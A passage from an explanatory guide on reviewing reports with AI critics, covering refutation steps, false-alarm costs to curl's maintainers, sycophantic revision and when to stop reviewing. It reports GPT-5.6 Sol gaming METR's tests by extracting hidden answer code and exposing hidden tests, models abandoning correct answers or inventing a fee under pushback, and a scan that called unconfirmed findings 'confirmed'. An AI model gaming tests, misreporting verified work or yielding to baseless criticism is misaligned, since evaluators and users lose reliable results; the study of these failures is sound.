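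These results all come from old models, so the percentages are mostly of historical interest. The difficulties with context, importance and support remain. A short example shows how a sentence can mislead even when a search confirms its numbers.

### Two real numbers in a misleading sentence

> AI task horizons double every 89 days, and GPT-5.6 Sol reached 270 hours.

The example sentence is made up, but METR published both numbers. Split and rewritten to stand alone, it contains two claims: the 50% time horizon of leading AI models doubles every 89 days, and GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, has a 50% time horizon of 270 hours. If the second claim were shortened to "GPT-5.6 Sol reached 270 hours", the reviewer could end up looking for evidence that the model worked for eleven days without stopping. METR warns against this reading in its FAQ, because the horizon measures how long the task takes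 a person.

The 89 days come from *Time Horizon 1.1*, which gives three doubling times for three periods. The last column below is simple arithmetic.

| Models included | Doubling time | Growth in a year at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196.5 days | 3.6 times |
| Since 2023 | 130.8 days (95% interval 107 to 161) | 6.9 times |
| Since 2024 | 88.6 days | 17 times |

The sentence leaves out the starting year, and the choice of year changes the annual growth almost fivefold. The most recent period is arguably the right one to use if progress has sped up, but METR gave no confidence interval for it, and a shorter period contains fewer models. The phrase "AI task horizons" is also too broad. Horizons in mathematics are similar to those in software, but METR found that horizons for operating a computer by looking at the screen are 40 to 100 times shorter.

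The table is also slightly out of date. In March 2026, METR (2026) described a correction to its statistical model that lowered recent 50% horizons by up to 20% and earlier ones by less. This should lengthen the doubling time, but probably by only a few days, because a 20% drop is about a third of one doubling and there have been about eight doublings since 2024.

An independent reanalysis, *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), supports this stability. It allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people, and doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons of individual models were less robust. Counting failed human attempts raised them by 28–47%, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3.

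The uncertainty is far greater for GPT-5.6 Sol. METR (2026) reported in June that the model had cheated more often than any other public model it had tested with the same basic set-up. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. In others, it added code to its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests. The horizon depends almost entirely on how one treats these attempts.

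| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

METR doesn't consider any of these measurements robust. The 270-hour figure is especially weak because no task METR tested takes a person more than 30 hours, so the figure extrapolates to work at least nine times longer. METR calls measurements above 16 hours unreliable. From other benchmark scores and the long-term trend, it concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly ahead of the best existing models at software and research tasks, which is close to the opposite of what a reader would infer from "reached 270 hours".

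(A careful reviewer would also record that OpenAI had to approve the post before publication, and that OpenAI supplied the other benchmark scores. METR says the approval process didn't change its conclusions.)

The word "and" also wrongly makes the two figures look like parts of one trend. Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, had a horizon of 320 minutes in the January table. Doubling every 89 days would bring that to about 28 hours by late June 2026. The 270-hour figure is nearly ten times as long, which a reviewer who checked each number separately would miss.

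Both claims therefore get the verdict "supported only with a missing qualification". The author can keep the 89-day figure after adding the period, the type of task and the date of the table. The author should remove the 270-hour figure rather than qualify it, because it counts cheating as success and lies far outside the range of the test.

The reviewer should also look for newer evidence before suggesting a replacement. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented further METR evaluations of public models in November 2026, and anyone writing after that date should start there. For a text written in the summer of 2026, a sound version would be: "In METR's January 2026 figures, the length of software tasks leading models complete half the time had doubled about every 89 days since 2024. METR's tests of GPT-5.6 Sol in June gave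 no reliable figure."

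## Separating real findings from false alarms

A reviewer's list usually mixes real errors with false alarms, and somebody has to tell them apart before acting on them.

### The arithmetic of rare errors

Suppose a report makes 1,000 claims, 20 of them wrong, and a reviewer flags 70% of the wrong claims and 5% of the sound ones. The reviewer then flags 14 wrong claims and 49 of the 980 sound ones, so only 14 of its 63 findings are right, a precision of 22%.

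In a refutation step, a second reviewer tries to disprove each finding. Suppose this reviewer discards 80% of the false alarms and, by mistake, 10% of the real findings.

| | Right findings | False alarms | Precision | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After the first review | 14 | 49 | 22% | 70% |
| After the refutation step | 12.6 | 9.8 | 56% | 63% |

The fractions are averages over many such reports. If a person needs ten minutes to check each finding, the refutation step cuts the work from ten and a half hours to under four, but the review misses one or two more errors.

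The improvement depends on how much better the real findings survive than the false alarms do:

$$\frac{\text{right}}{\text{wrong}}\text{ after}=\frac{\text{right}}{\text{wrong}}\text{ before}\times\frac{\text{share of real findings kept}}{\text{share of false alarms kept}}=\frac{14}{49}\times\frac{0.9}{0.2}\approx1.29$$

That is a precision of 56%, or 1.29 right findings for each wrong one. A refuter that discarded 80% of all findings at random would leave the precision at 22% and cut the detection rate to 14%, so a high discard rate is not evidence that a refuter can tell real findings from false ones.

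Refutation is less useful on a draft with many errors. If 200 of the 1,000 claims were wrong, the same reviewer would return 140 real findings and 40 false alarms, a precision of 78%. Refutation would then remove 32 of the false alarms but also 14 real findings. In the report with 20 errors, it removes 39 false alarms and only one or two real findings.

A second refutation step would raise precision to 85% and lower detection to 57% if it worked as well as the first. It probably wouldn't work that well with a similar refuter, because the remaining false alarms are the ones the first refuter failed to reject.

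Making the first reviewer more cautious, as OpenAI could do by shortening CriticGPT's critiques, also reduces false alarms but misses more errors. A refuter may achieve a better tradeoff because it can focus entirely on 63 specific findings instead of 1,000 claims.

### How Refute-or-Promote works

*Refute-or-Promote* (Agarwal, 2026) gives the most detailed account of refutation steps on real software. Agarwal, a security researcher, spent 31 days searching for defects in seven targets, including encryption libraries, compilers and the official C++ standard. Agents proposed suspected defects, and other agents tried to disprove them before he reported any.

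Several agents searched for exploitable flaws in parallel, each with its own part of the code and its own background material, such as past flaws in similar programs. Each agent had to explain why a candidate flaw might not be exploitable before submitting it. The candidates then went through four stages.

| Stage | What happens | What goes forward |
|---|---|---|
| A | One agent argues that the candidate is real and two argue that it isn't | Candidates with a plausible case for them and no refutation based on the code |
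| B | Two agents argue for the candidate and three against, with different amounts of background | Candidates that survive a joint assessment of both sides |
| C | An agent tests the candidate on the actual software, and others challenge its claimed severity | Confirmed candidates, plus strong but untested ones, which carry a warning |
| D | A model of another family criticises the candidate from a short summary | Candidates it can't refute (if it refutes only part of one, that candidate returns to an earlier stage) |

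Agarwal's rule requires a successful test before any candidate is reported as a flaw, including candidates that carry a warning. A person reads the final reports and can overrule the agents.

Separate agents argue for and against each candidate because an agent told only to refute can reject everything, and one told only to support can convince itself of anything. In stage A, the agents arguing against a candidate see the claim but not the supporting agent's reasoning, so that reasoning can't sway them. In stage B, one opponent gets the full background, one gets only the claim, and a stronger model gets a selective summary. Agarwal gives more weight to disagreement from an agent that starts without the background than to agreement among agents that have all read the same material.

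### What it discarded

The process discarded about 135 of some 171 candidates, or 79%. Agarwal worked out afterwards which stage had removed each one, and nobody else checked his sorting. He estimated that stage A removed about 63% of the candidates and stage B about 42% of those left. This breakdown is evidently rough, because those two rates already account for about 134 discards, leaving almost none for stages C and D, yet he credits the model from another family with about five.

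He was still developing the rules during much of this work. When he applied the consolidated version to two later projects, the process discarded 25 of 30 candidates, or 83%. That is close to the overall figure, but with only 30 candidates, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 66% to 93%.

An excellent filter and a random one could both discard 79% of candidates, so what happened to the roughly 36 that remained is better evidence of the filter's quality. Among the security results, Agarwal lists four CVEs (entries in the public catalogue of security flaws) and eight fixes that projects accepted without a CVE. If each of these came from a different candidate, outsiders had accepted about a third of the remaining candidates when he wrote. Others were still under review or confidential, so the precision of the final list could be a third or higher, and even a third is respectable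 for security reports.

Agarwal didn't measure the detection rate, so nobody knows how many of the 135 discarded candidates were real flaws. He also didn't test the process with one part removed at a time (ablation), so nobody can tell which parts were worth including. The model from a different family rejected few candidates, but it came last and saw only those that had passed every earlier check. In one project, it also found mistakes in 3 of 19 proposed repairs that agents from the first family had approved.

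One experienced operator did all of this, choosing the targets and improving his instructions as he went. He writes that no vulnerability was discovered autonomously. Someone with less knowledge of security could copy the stages and get much worse results.

### Two unanimous mistakes

In an early search of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, agents reported that the software responded differently to two kinds of tampered message, and that an attacker could learn something from the difference. Ten dedicated reviewers, including one running a stronger model, agreed that the flaw was real. Agarwal counts more than 80 agents that endorsed the finding. An agent in a fresh session then compiled OpenSSL and ran three test cases. The two cases that mattered returned identical values, so the flaw didn't exist.

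The agents shared a hidden assumption that a correctly formatted message would always reveal the real key. This is true only of the original message. A tampered message, even if correctly formatted, produces a wrong key, a later check rejects it, and the outcome looks the same as for a badly formatted message.

If each of the ten reviewers had an 80% chance of recognizing that the finding was false, and their mistakes were unrelated, all ten would accept it about once in ten million cases. A shared assumption explains their agreement far better than coincidence does.

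The opposite mistake happened with lcms2, a library that converts colours between devices. The agents unanimously rejected a candidate flaw because the smallest file that could trigger it seemed to be 174 megabytes, and they saw no plausible way for an attacker to deliver a file that large. Agarwal overrode the rejection. An agent given the new task of finding other ways to reach the same flaw found a 4.8-kilobyte file that triggered it. The flaw was real and later received a CVE.

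Agarwal concludes that unanimity shouldn't by itself raise confidence. That goes slightly beyond his evidence, since he describes the unanimous verdicts that were wrong but doesn't count the ones that were right. A safer conclusion is that ten similar reviewers who agree provide little more evidence than one. He suggests following every unanimous rejection with an agent assigned to confirm the rejected candidate, but he hasn't tested this.

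### What argument alone cannot settle

In both cases, the agents reasoned sensibly from a premise that nobody had checked. A better argument sometimes exposes such a premise. In the search of wolfSSL, another encryption library, three agents misread the order in which a number's parts are stored, and a stronger model in a fresh session caught the error by reading the same material. The reviewers in the OpenSSL case had the same chance to catch the faulty premise but missed it.

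Answering some questions requires evidence from outside the argument. The OpenSSL finding was about what a program does when it runs, so running it was the natural check. Agarwal thinks the agents neglected this check partly because of habits from his work on the C++ standard, where there was only text to reason about.

The lcms2 rejection depended on a claim that no small file would work. Failing to think of a file that works is weak evidence for such a claim. Searching for one is better, and finding one would disprove the claim, but a search can prove it only if it covers every possibility.

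Reviewers also need outside evidence to tell whether an apparent defect is intentional. During the C++ work, several agents confirmed a defect that turned out to be a deliberate design decision. The decision was recorded only in a list of changes between versions of a proposal, so the agents couldn't have learned of it from the standard.

False alarms also arise in mathematics. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026), a description of tools for economic theorists, describes a workflow in which one model proposes results, a model from another company attacks them, and the human author sorts the objections. Many of the objections are false alarms, in which the attacking model flags standard conventions as errors, demands needless generality, or makes too much of degenerate cases. A valid objection gives a concrete counterexample or identifies a step that doesn't follow. Under the paper's instructions, the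 author therefore checks the algebra before accepting or rejecting any objection.

A refuter should meet the same standard as the original reviewer. To discard a finding, it should produce the line of code that prevents the problem, the calculation that comes out differently, or the source that answers the objection. "This seems unlikely in practice" isn't enough. If the refuter can't produce such evidence, the finding should stay on the list as unresolved.

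A refutation is also an argument, so the denial test applies to it. For lcms2, the test would have shown that the whole rejection depended on the premise "only a very large file triggers the fault". If reviewers keep a one-line reason with each discarded finding, they can reopen the finding if that reason turns out to be wrong.

Tests can also mislead. In the wolfSSL work, one test seemed to confirm a leak of secret information, but it was detecting a value that the test itself had computed. Agarwal then required tests to measure the target's behaviour and not their own by-products. A control run is a good way to enforce this rule. For the "/safedir" function, the tester could request `/safedir_backup/keys.txt` from both the original and a version repaired with `commonpath`. If both versions appear to open the file, the test or the repair is faulty.

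### A statistical test as the filter

In some fields, a calculation can show that a criticism is wrong. *CriticAL* (Li, Vajipey and colleagues, 2024) criticises statistical models, which are equations that describe how a set of data could have arisen. It was built on GPT-4 Turbo, now an old language model, but the calculation that filters the criticisms doesn't depend on which language model proposes them.

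A language model reads a description of the data and the statistical model, then suggests a way the statistical model might fail to fit the data. It has to write the suggestion as a short program that calculates one number from a dataset. The system runs the program on the real data and on many artificial datasets generated from the statistical model. If the number from the real data is typical of those from the artificial datasets, the system drops the criticism.

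The measure of "ordinary" is a p-value, the share of artificial datasets whose number is at least as large as the real one:

$$p=\frac{\text{artificial datasets with a number at least as large as the real one}}{\text{all artificial datasets}}$$

Suppose a model of helpline calls assumes that they arrive independently. The critic suspects that they come in bursts, so it divides the variance of the daily number of calls by the mean. Independent calls would give a ratio of about 1, but the real data gives 1.9. If only 3 of 10,000 datasets simulated from the model reach 1.9, the p-value is 0.0003, and the critic's suspicion is reasonable.

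The more criticisms a reviewer tries, the more likely it is that at least one will be a false alarm. With a threshold of 0.01, twenty independent tests of a good model have about an 18% chance of producing at least one. Li and colleagues use the Bonferroni correction, which multiplies each p-value by the number of tests. The p-value for the helpline result rises to 0.006, which is still below the threshold. Had 30 of the 10,000 datasets reached 1.9, the p-value would have been 0.003 before correction and 0.06 after it, and the system would have dropped the criticism.

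One test of the system used artificial data about radon, a radioactive gas that collects in houses. The radon levels depended on the amount of uranium and the floor where they were measured, but the statistical model left out the floor. The data also included two irrelevant columns, county and soil, as distractions. The language model wrote twenty criticisms, and the filter kept five. In four of those, the language model correctly reported that radon varied by floor. In the fifth, it correctly reported that the statistical model got the range of radon levels wrong, but didn't identify the missing floor as the cause.

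For comparison, a language model criticised the same statistical model from tables of data and predictions, with no test to filter its remarks. It recommended general extensions, and a program that revised the statistical model in response often added every available column, including irrelevant ones. Even the correct remark about the range led to such revisions when it passed through the filter, because it didn't indicate what to change.

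Li and colleagues also tested the filter on datasets generated by the model under criticism, where any objection was a false alarm. The false-alarm rate, the share of these datasets that the system wrongly flagged, followed the chosen threshold. The user can therefore set the rate in advance, which is a big advantage over using a language model as the refuter.

However, the method needs a statistical model that can generate artificial data, which most reports and arguments don't provide. It also can't test a criticism that the language model never proposes. With enough data, even a trivial mismatch becomes statistically significant, so someone still has to decide whether it matters.

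### What false reports cost software maintainers

When reviewers skip the filtering, whoever receives the findings has to do it. This has happened unusually publicly to maintainers of free software. The best-known case is curl, a program for transferring data that has more than twenty billion installations. From April 2019 until 31 January 2026, curl ran a bug bounty programme, which offered a payment for each report of a real security flaw.

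Agarwal writes that curl's bug bounty closed after AI-generated submissions had pushed the share of reports that were confirmed below 5%. In *The end of the curl bug-bounty*, Stenberg (2026), the project's lead developer, confirms that the share fell from above 15% in earlier years to below 5% from 2025. But he attributes the fall to three trends together: worthless AI-written reports, worse reports from people, and reporters who seemed more interested in finding vulnerabilities than in helping to fix them. He also suggests that researchers may have already made the easy discoveries in the first five years.

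His earlier figures support the wider explanation. In *Death by a thousand slops*, Stenberg (2025) estimated that about 20% of that year's submissions were obvious AI "slop" and about 5% were genuine vulnerabilities. The other three-quarters or so were neither, though he suspected that AI had misled some of those reporters too. Over the same period, other projects that paid bounties, including Ruby, Node and Rails, saw no meaningful rise in reports. Their reporters had access to the same AI tools, so something about curl's programme must also have mattered. Stenberg suspected the money, but said the exact reason was unclear.

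Curl ended the payments but kept accepting reports. The programme had been useful, uncovering 87 confirmed vulnerabilities and paying out more than $100,000 over its life.

The time spent on each report shows why low precision hurts. Three or four members of curl's seven-person security team looked at each one, for anything from 30 minutes to three hours each. That comes to between 1.5 and 12 hours of work per report. If 5% of reports are genuine, the team spends 30 to 240 hours for each vulnerability it confirms. At 15%, it spends 10 to 80. Some of the team had perhaps three hours a week for curl. (The rejected reports weren't all worthless, since some described ordinary bugs.)

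The flood of bad reports stopped sooner than many people expected. Curl had moved its reporting to GitHub when the bounty ended. In *curl security moves again*, Stenberg (2026) called this a mistake and announced a return to the old platform from 1 March, still without payments. Stenberg (2026) wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* that slop was no longer a problem by April. The share of reports that were confirmed was back at 15–16%, and nearly every report now involved AI.

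AI tools improved during those months, which probably explains at least part of the change, so the end of the payments probably doesn't explain all of it. Maintainers of many other projects, including Firefox, Python and the Linux kernel, told Stenberg in an informal poll that they had seen the same change.

The precision of curl's security reports tripled, but the team's workload more than tripled too. In mid-2025, curl received about two reports a week. By May 2026, it was receiving more than one a day (Stenberg, 2026, *The pressure*). At seven reports a week and the same effort per report, the team would need 10 to 84 hours a week, compared with 3 to 24 before.

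This is a reason to judge a reviewer by more than the number of problems it finds. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026), a paper on the economics of finding bugs, proposes counting accepted fixes per hour of maintainers' time instead of candidates per dollar. The choice of measure changes how cheap a method looks. Agarwal puts his cost at about $62 per CVE, but that is the price of his software subscription divided by four, and it excludes his own labour and the hours maintainers spent on his reports.

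### Checking a finding before sending it

A reviewer's assurance that it has checked its findings isn't enough to show that they're real. In *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*, Stenberg (2026) describes a scan of curl's code with Mythos, an Anthropic model. The report listed five "confirmed" security vulnerabilities. According to the report, the main session had re-examined the source for every candidate. After several hours of work, curl's team accepted one of the five as a low-severity vulnerability. Another was an ordinary bug, and the other three were false alarms about limitations that curl's documentation already described.

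Five findings is a small sample, and the same scan also reported about twenty ordinary bugs with hardly any false alarms. The model seems to have read the code well. The three mistakes were about curl's guarantees to its users, so a refuter told to check the documentation might have caught them.

In *Copilot or Culprit?*, Liu, Lyu and colleagues (2026) examined 120,918 bug reports to 101 open-source projects between January 2024 and September 2026 and identified AI involvement in 3,000 of them. These reports were more complete than the others, but maintainers confirmed them at about the same rate after adjustment for project and date.

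Reports were more likely to be valid when AI had helped to reproduce the bug. Their odds of being valid were 2.25 times as high (95% interval 1.16 to 4.38), which would raise a 50% chance to 69%. AI help with writing the report made no clear difference (odds 1.05 times as high). Selection may explain part of the reproduction result, because someone who tries and fails to reproduce a bug often won't report it. Maintainers would still benefit from that selection, since fewer invalid reports would reach them.

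The comparison between AI reports and others is less reliable. A language model labelled the reports, and a second model and human reviewers checked its work, but they could detect AI use only where the discussion revealed it. If Stenberg is right that nearly every security report to curl now uses AI, the "other" group may contain a lot of undisclosed AI work, which would hide some of the difference.

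Liu and colleagues then submitted 53 reports of bugs that AI had found, following their own advice to make each bug reproducible, verify every claim, and have a person take responsibility. Maintainers had accepted 37 (70%) when the paper was written, compared with about 26% for AI-discovered bugs in the main dataset. The two groups differ in more than the method, since the 53 reports came from security researchers who knew they would publish the results. Still, the gap is large, and 14 of the remaining 16 reports were awaiting a verdict.

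A reproducer (the steps or short program that should trigger a bug) also needs checking if an AI wrote it. Maintainers rejected 23.5% of openly AI-generated reproducers, compared with 5.1% of the others, though the AI-generated sample was small. Before sending one, the reporter can run it on a clean copy of the released software and confirm that the failure comes from that software and not the reproducer.

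## Acting on the findings and deciding when to stop

For each finding that isn't a false alarm, the author needs to correct the text, qualify the claim, answer the objection without changing the text, or record the matter as open.

### Four decisions and a log

A log with one row per finding shows people outside the review what happened to each finding. This example log is for the clinic report, which claimed that text-message reminders had cut missed appointments by 40% and recommended them to all twelve clinics in the region. The check results are made up.

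| No. | Passage and problem | Check and result | Decision | What changed, or why nothing did | Decided by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "by 40%, from 200 in January to 150 in June": wrong percentage | 50 ÷ 200 = 25% | Correct | "40%" became "25%" | Author |
| 2 | "cut missed appointments": June may have had fewer appointments to miss | The records show 2,000 appointments in each month | Answer | Nothing, because the totals rule this out | Author |
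| 3 | "cut missed appointments": something else may have caused the fall | The clinic also introduced online cancellation in April | Qualify | The sentence now mentions both changes and claims only that the fall came after them | Clinic manager |
| 4 | "All twelve clinics": some may already send reminders | Nobody has records from the other eleven | Open | The recommendation is now provisional, and the authority will ask the clinics | Health authority |

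A correction replaces a false statement, and a qualification adds a condition that keeps readers from concluding too much. An answer has to include evidence, as in row 2, or an author could dismiss any finding just by disagreeing with it.

An open entry in the log should state what would close it. *RAudit* (Chang and Geng, 2026) describes a useful way to do this, called informed refusal. When well-argued positions still conflict at the end of a discussion between models, the system lists the answers still in dispute, the missing evidence, and a question that would settle the matter, instead of picking a winner. If the conclusion depends on an open finding, the author should also mention that finding in the text, since most readers will never see the log.

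A third person could check whether an author dealt with every finding by using a classification from *Auditing Pairwise Equivalence Judgments* (Byun, Wang and colleagues, 2026). In the system it describes, one model proposed biological explanations for unexpected experimental results, another criticised them, and the first replied and revised its explanations. A judge model then split each critique into separate demands and labelled the reply to each.

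| Label | What the reply does | Share of 332 demands |
|---|---|---|
| Conceded | Withdraws, corrects or weakens the claim | 61% |
| Answered | Gives a reason, evidence or a stated ground for refusing | 27% |
| Partial | Meets part of the demand, for example by admitting an error without supplying the right figure | 9% |
| Dropped | Doesn't take up the demand at all | 3% |

"Dropped" is the label to look for in a log because it marks findings that disappeared without a decision. But the judge was told to ignore which side was right, so the labels show only whether the author engaged with a demand. An author that gave in to every false alarm would be labeled as conceding each time, even though the critic was wrong.

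### Who should decide

The author usually knows the work best but may defend its own text. *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision* (2026) found little sign of this when models decided whether to accept fixes that had already passed a check. Models accepted 84.0% of the fixes to their own drafts, and models from other families accepted the same share. With only 27 drafts, the true gap could be nearly 14 percentage points either way. In a further test, author models refused 39 fixes, and in 38 of those cases they objected that the fix was inadequate or broke something. Every fix was good, so the experiment can't show whether author models would refuse a bad one.

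Chang and Geng give an example of a model accepting a bad critique. A buyer with a budget of $400,000 wants a $350,000 house that carries fees of 5% and 12%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet correctly calculated that the total was $9,500 over budget. The auditing model approved the calculation but asked whether the user's hint of $11,403 meant a setup fee was missing. Claude then invented such a fee and changed its answer to $11,403.

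A technical-sounding objection can have the same effect. In an example from *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (2026), the author model correctly answered 17 to a geometry problem about counting circles. The reviewer cited the nine-point circle, a real object in geometry, to argue that the number must be smaller. The author model then changed its answer to 7.

It is better to tell the author to change the text only if a finding's evidence holds up, and to record that evidence, than to tell it to stand firm, because it also needs to accept real corrections. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) distinguishes "unsupported yielding", in which a model abandons a correct answer after pushback that contains no new information, from "rational updating", in which it corrects a wrong answer after receiving relevant evidence. As the title states,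 suppressing the first can impair the second. The model should also reason before it replies. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) reports that the length of the reply affects whether a bare challenge makes models abandon right answers or correct wrong ones.

When the author and the reviewer disagree about a fact, a check should settle it. *RTLReviewBench* (2026), a test of models that review hardware designs, recommends running a simulation or combining different models rather than asking the same model again. A person should decide questions that no check can settle, such as whether a qualified claim still justifies the recommendation.

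### Does revision improve the answers?

Chang and Geng measured how often criticism corrected wrong answers and how often it made right answers wrong. Five models judged claims about cause and effect in short stories, each containing a trap, such as two things that rise and fall together only because a third causes both. GPT-4o acted as auditor without seeing the right answers. It checked whether each model's reasoning supported its conclusion, and the model then revised its answer. In the strictest version, the auditor also named the trap, and the model had to draw a diagram of the causes before concluding.

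| Model | Accuracy before criticism | Change after revision (percentage points) | Share of right answers abandoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 40.7% | +9.7 | 29.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 33.2% | +8.0 | 21.2% |
| GPT-3.5 | 46.9% | +0.9 | 32.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 49.6% | +0.9 | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 51.8% | −2.2 | 22.3% |

Only the gains for Llama and Claude were statistically significant. Those two models also started with the lowest accuracy, so they had more wrong answers to correct and fewer right ones to lose. Every model abandoned more than a fifth of its right answers, and about half of the errors the auditor detected were left uncorrected.

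The paper reports 1,000 cases per model, but every accuracy and change in the table matches a whole number of cases out of 226, the size of a subsample mentioned in an appendix. If the results come from that subsample, the margins of error are about twice the 3 points that Chang and Geng report, though the two large gains would still exceed them.

In a separate comparison, two judge models assessed the same responses. Each figure is the number of answers that criticism corrected minus the number it made worse.

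| Model that revised | According to GPT-4o | According to GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +42 | +36 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | +30 | −11 |
| GPT-3.5 | +20 | −10 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +11 | −5 |
| GPT-4o | −10 | −42 |

GPT-4o judged that criticism helped four of the five models, but GPT-5.2 judged that it helped only one. Chang and Geng conclude that GPT-4o, the weaker judge, missed the harm. That's plausible, but the disagreement alone can't show which judge is right. GPT-4o was also the default auditor, so it may have been approving revisions based on its own criticism. The model that judges a revision should not be the one that requested it.

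The models changed both right and wrong answers more often when the criticism was sterner. On the causal questions, they abandoned 19.3% of their right answers after polite criticism and 28.8% after authoritative criticism, while the share of wrong answers they corrected rose only from 25.2% to 30.7%. On mathematics problems where a user had suggested a wrong answer, authoritative criticism worked better, apparently because it gave the models a reason to ignore the user.

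### A critic that makes a search worse

Criticism can also do harm by wasting attempts. *The Critic Can Hurt* (Du, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studied automated searches for the best way to build a prediction model from a table of data. After each attempt, a critic (a language model) assessed the results and named the next option to try. The search had eight attempts and 96 options to choose from, and it kept the best result. The study scored results by AUC, the chance that the prediction model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect model.

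With Llama-3.1-8B as the critic, the search did worse than picking options at random on seven of eight datasets. The score typically fell by about 0.03, but on one dataset it fell from 0.93 to 0.68. Even a perfect critic could have improved on random picking by less than 0.01, because random picking already came close to the best available option.

A bad suggestion can't lower the best result so far, so it wastes only that attempt. Du and colleagues confirmed this by replacing good suggestions with random ones, which lowered the final result by less than 0.005 even when every good suggestion was replaced. Deliberately bad suggestions lowered it by more than 0.01 once they made up 60–90% of the total on the main datasets. The harmful errors are therefore those that repeatedly steer the search away from good options.

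In an idealised model of the search, a critic can help on average only if

$$q(m-1)>\beta$$

Here $q$ is the chance that a suggestion is as good as the best of $m$ random picks, and $\beta$ is the chance that it's useless. Other suggestions are no better than random. With $q=0.2$, $m=3$ and $\beta=0.5$, the left side is 0.4, and eight attempts with the critic are worth about 7.2 random ones. Meeting the condition doesn't guarantee a benefit.

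The harm was greatest with a weak critic, few options and few attempts. The loss of 0.245 on the worst dataset disappeared with 250 options and 20 attempts, although Du and colleagues changed both numbers at once. Stronger critics generally did less harm, but Llama-3.3-70B still did worse than picking at random on five of six datasets.

The proposed safeguard is a gate that makes the program ignore the next critique and pick an option at random when a suggestion scores too far below the best result so far. In a test on six datasets, the critic alone averaged 0.0054 below random picking, while a simple gate triggered by any failure to improve averaged 0.0005 above it. Neither this gate nor the more elaborate ones guarantee matching random picking on every dataset, since they can't recover attempts already wasted. The critique and the choice of option also came from a single model response,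 so the experiment can't separate the effects of bad criticism from those of bad choices.

An author revising a report has less protection than this search does, because a bad revision can overwrite a good passage. So the author should keep the earlier version and restore it if a change fails its check.

### What further rounds add

In *More Rounds, More Noise*, Song (2026) tested whether a second review finds more errors. He reused the 30 pieces of work from his study of fresh sessions, each with five planted errors. Claude Opus 4.6 reviewed each piece once or twice, always in a fresh session. The counts below are averages per piece and combine both rounds.

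| What the second reviewer saw | Planted errors found | False alarms | Detection rate | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No second review | 2.64 | 5.23 | 52.9% | 29.7% | 37.6% |
| The work and the first reviewer's questions | 2.96 | 9.17 | 59.1% | 19.7% | 29.3% |
| The work, the questions and answers to them | 3.03 | 8.47 | 60.7% | 20.4% | 30.3% |
| The work only | 3.10 | 9.70 | 62.0% | 16.8% | 26.3% |

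A new session, standing in for the author, wrote the answers. It saw only the work and the questions, so it had no inside knowledge. Song told the second reviewer to use the answers as reference, look for new errors in the work, and not criticise the exchange. In a pilot, he had also asked the reviewer to verify the answers, and it began reviewing them instead of the work. In one case, three of its four new findings were about the answers.

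With questions and answers, the second round found 0.37 more real errors and raised 3.24 more false alarms per piece, or about nine false alarms for each new error. It found nothing new in half of the pieces. In the ten-piece pilot, a third round lowered F1 from 27.0% to 21.6%.

Song attributes the drop in precision to reviewers inventing problems when under pressure to find something new. This may be true when the reviewer knows about the first round, but it can't explain the last row, where the second reviewer saw only the work. Pooling the two lists is enough to explain that result, because two reviews tend to find the same real errors but raise different false alarms. Song also counted duplicate findings against precision. Without the duplicates, precision would still drop from about a third for one review to about a quarter for two.

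When Song kept only findings that at least two of three independent reviews agreed on, F1 was slightly higher than for a single review (39.3% versus 37.6%), but he reports no significance test for the difference. Voting this way also discards any error that only one reviewer noticed.

*More Rounds, More Noise* builds on the first version of the fresh-session study, which Song later corrected. The corrections don't affect the comparison of rounds, since every review here used a fresh session. (The scores are higher than in the earlier study mainly because a new matching program recognises more findings written in Korean.)

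Nobody revised the work between Song's two rounds, but Byun and colleagues had the author model revise. They started from the same explanations each time and allowed zero, one or five rounds of criticism. They measured how often the final explanations differed and subtracted the differences that appeared when they repeated a run. Moving from zero rounds to one added 34.5 percentage points of difference, and moving from one to five added only 1.3.

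This doesn't show that the explanations stopped changing after one round. Pairs of one-round runs ended with different explanations in 58–76% of comparisons, whereas explanations from runs without criticism always matched. Later rounds could have kept changing the explanations without making the five-round runs differ more from the one-round runs. The study also can't show whether any of the changes were improvements, because it had no known right answers.

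### When to stop

Some systems stop when the draft stops changing. *AstroReview* (2025) describes a system that reviews and revises telescope proposals. The system stops when a new draft is nearly identical to the last and its score has risen by less than one point, or after three rounds at most. These rules limit the amount of computation, but a draft can stop changing while it still contains errors.

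The time it takes to find another real error is a better guide to when to stop. If each finding takes ten minutes to check, Song's figures imply about 30 minutes of checking per real error in the first round and about 98 in the second, excluding duplicates. A second full review by the same model is therefore hard to justify unless a missed error would have serious consequences.

The evidence supports the following rule, although nobody has tested it as a whole.

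1. Run one full review and check its findings.
2. Record a decision for each finding, and keep the earlier version of the text.
3. Recheck every changed passage and any claim that depends on it.
4. Stop when every finding has a decision, every change has passed its check, and the text acknowledges any open finding that affects the conclusion.
5. Start another full review only if there is something new to justify it, such as a different kind of reviewer, new evidence, or a revision that changed the conclusion.

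## Challenging a group that already agrees

A report contains its claims and at least some of the reasons for them, so a reviewer has something to attack. When a group agrees on a view, most of the members' reasons are unstated, and those reasons may differ from one person to the next.

Suppose the health authority's board agrees that all twelve clinics should send text-message reminders. One member relies on the Northside figures, another has heard that the staff like the system, and a third assumes that the other two have looked into it. If a reviewer refutes the Northside figures, the first member may adopt the second member's reason. The vote would then stay the same, and the written recommendation might not mention any of this.

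### Facts that nobody shares

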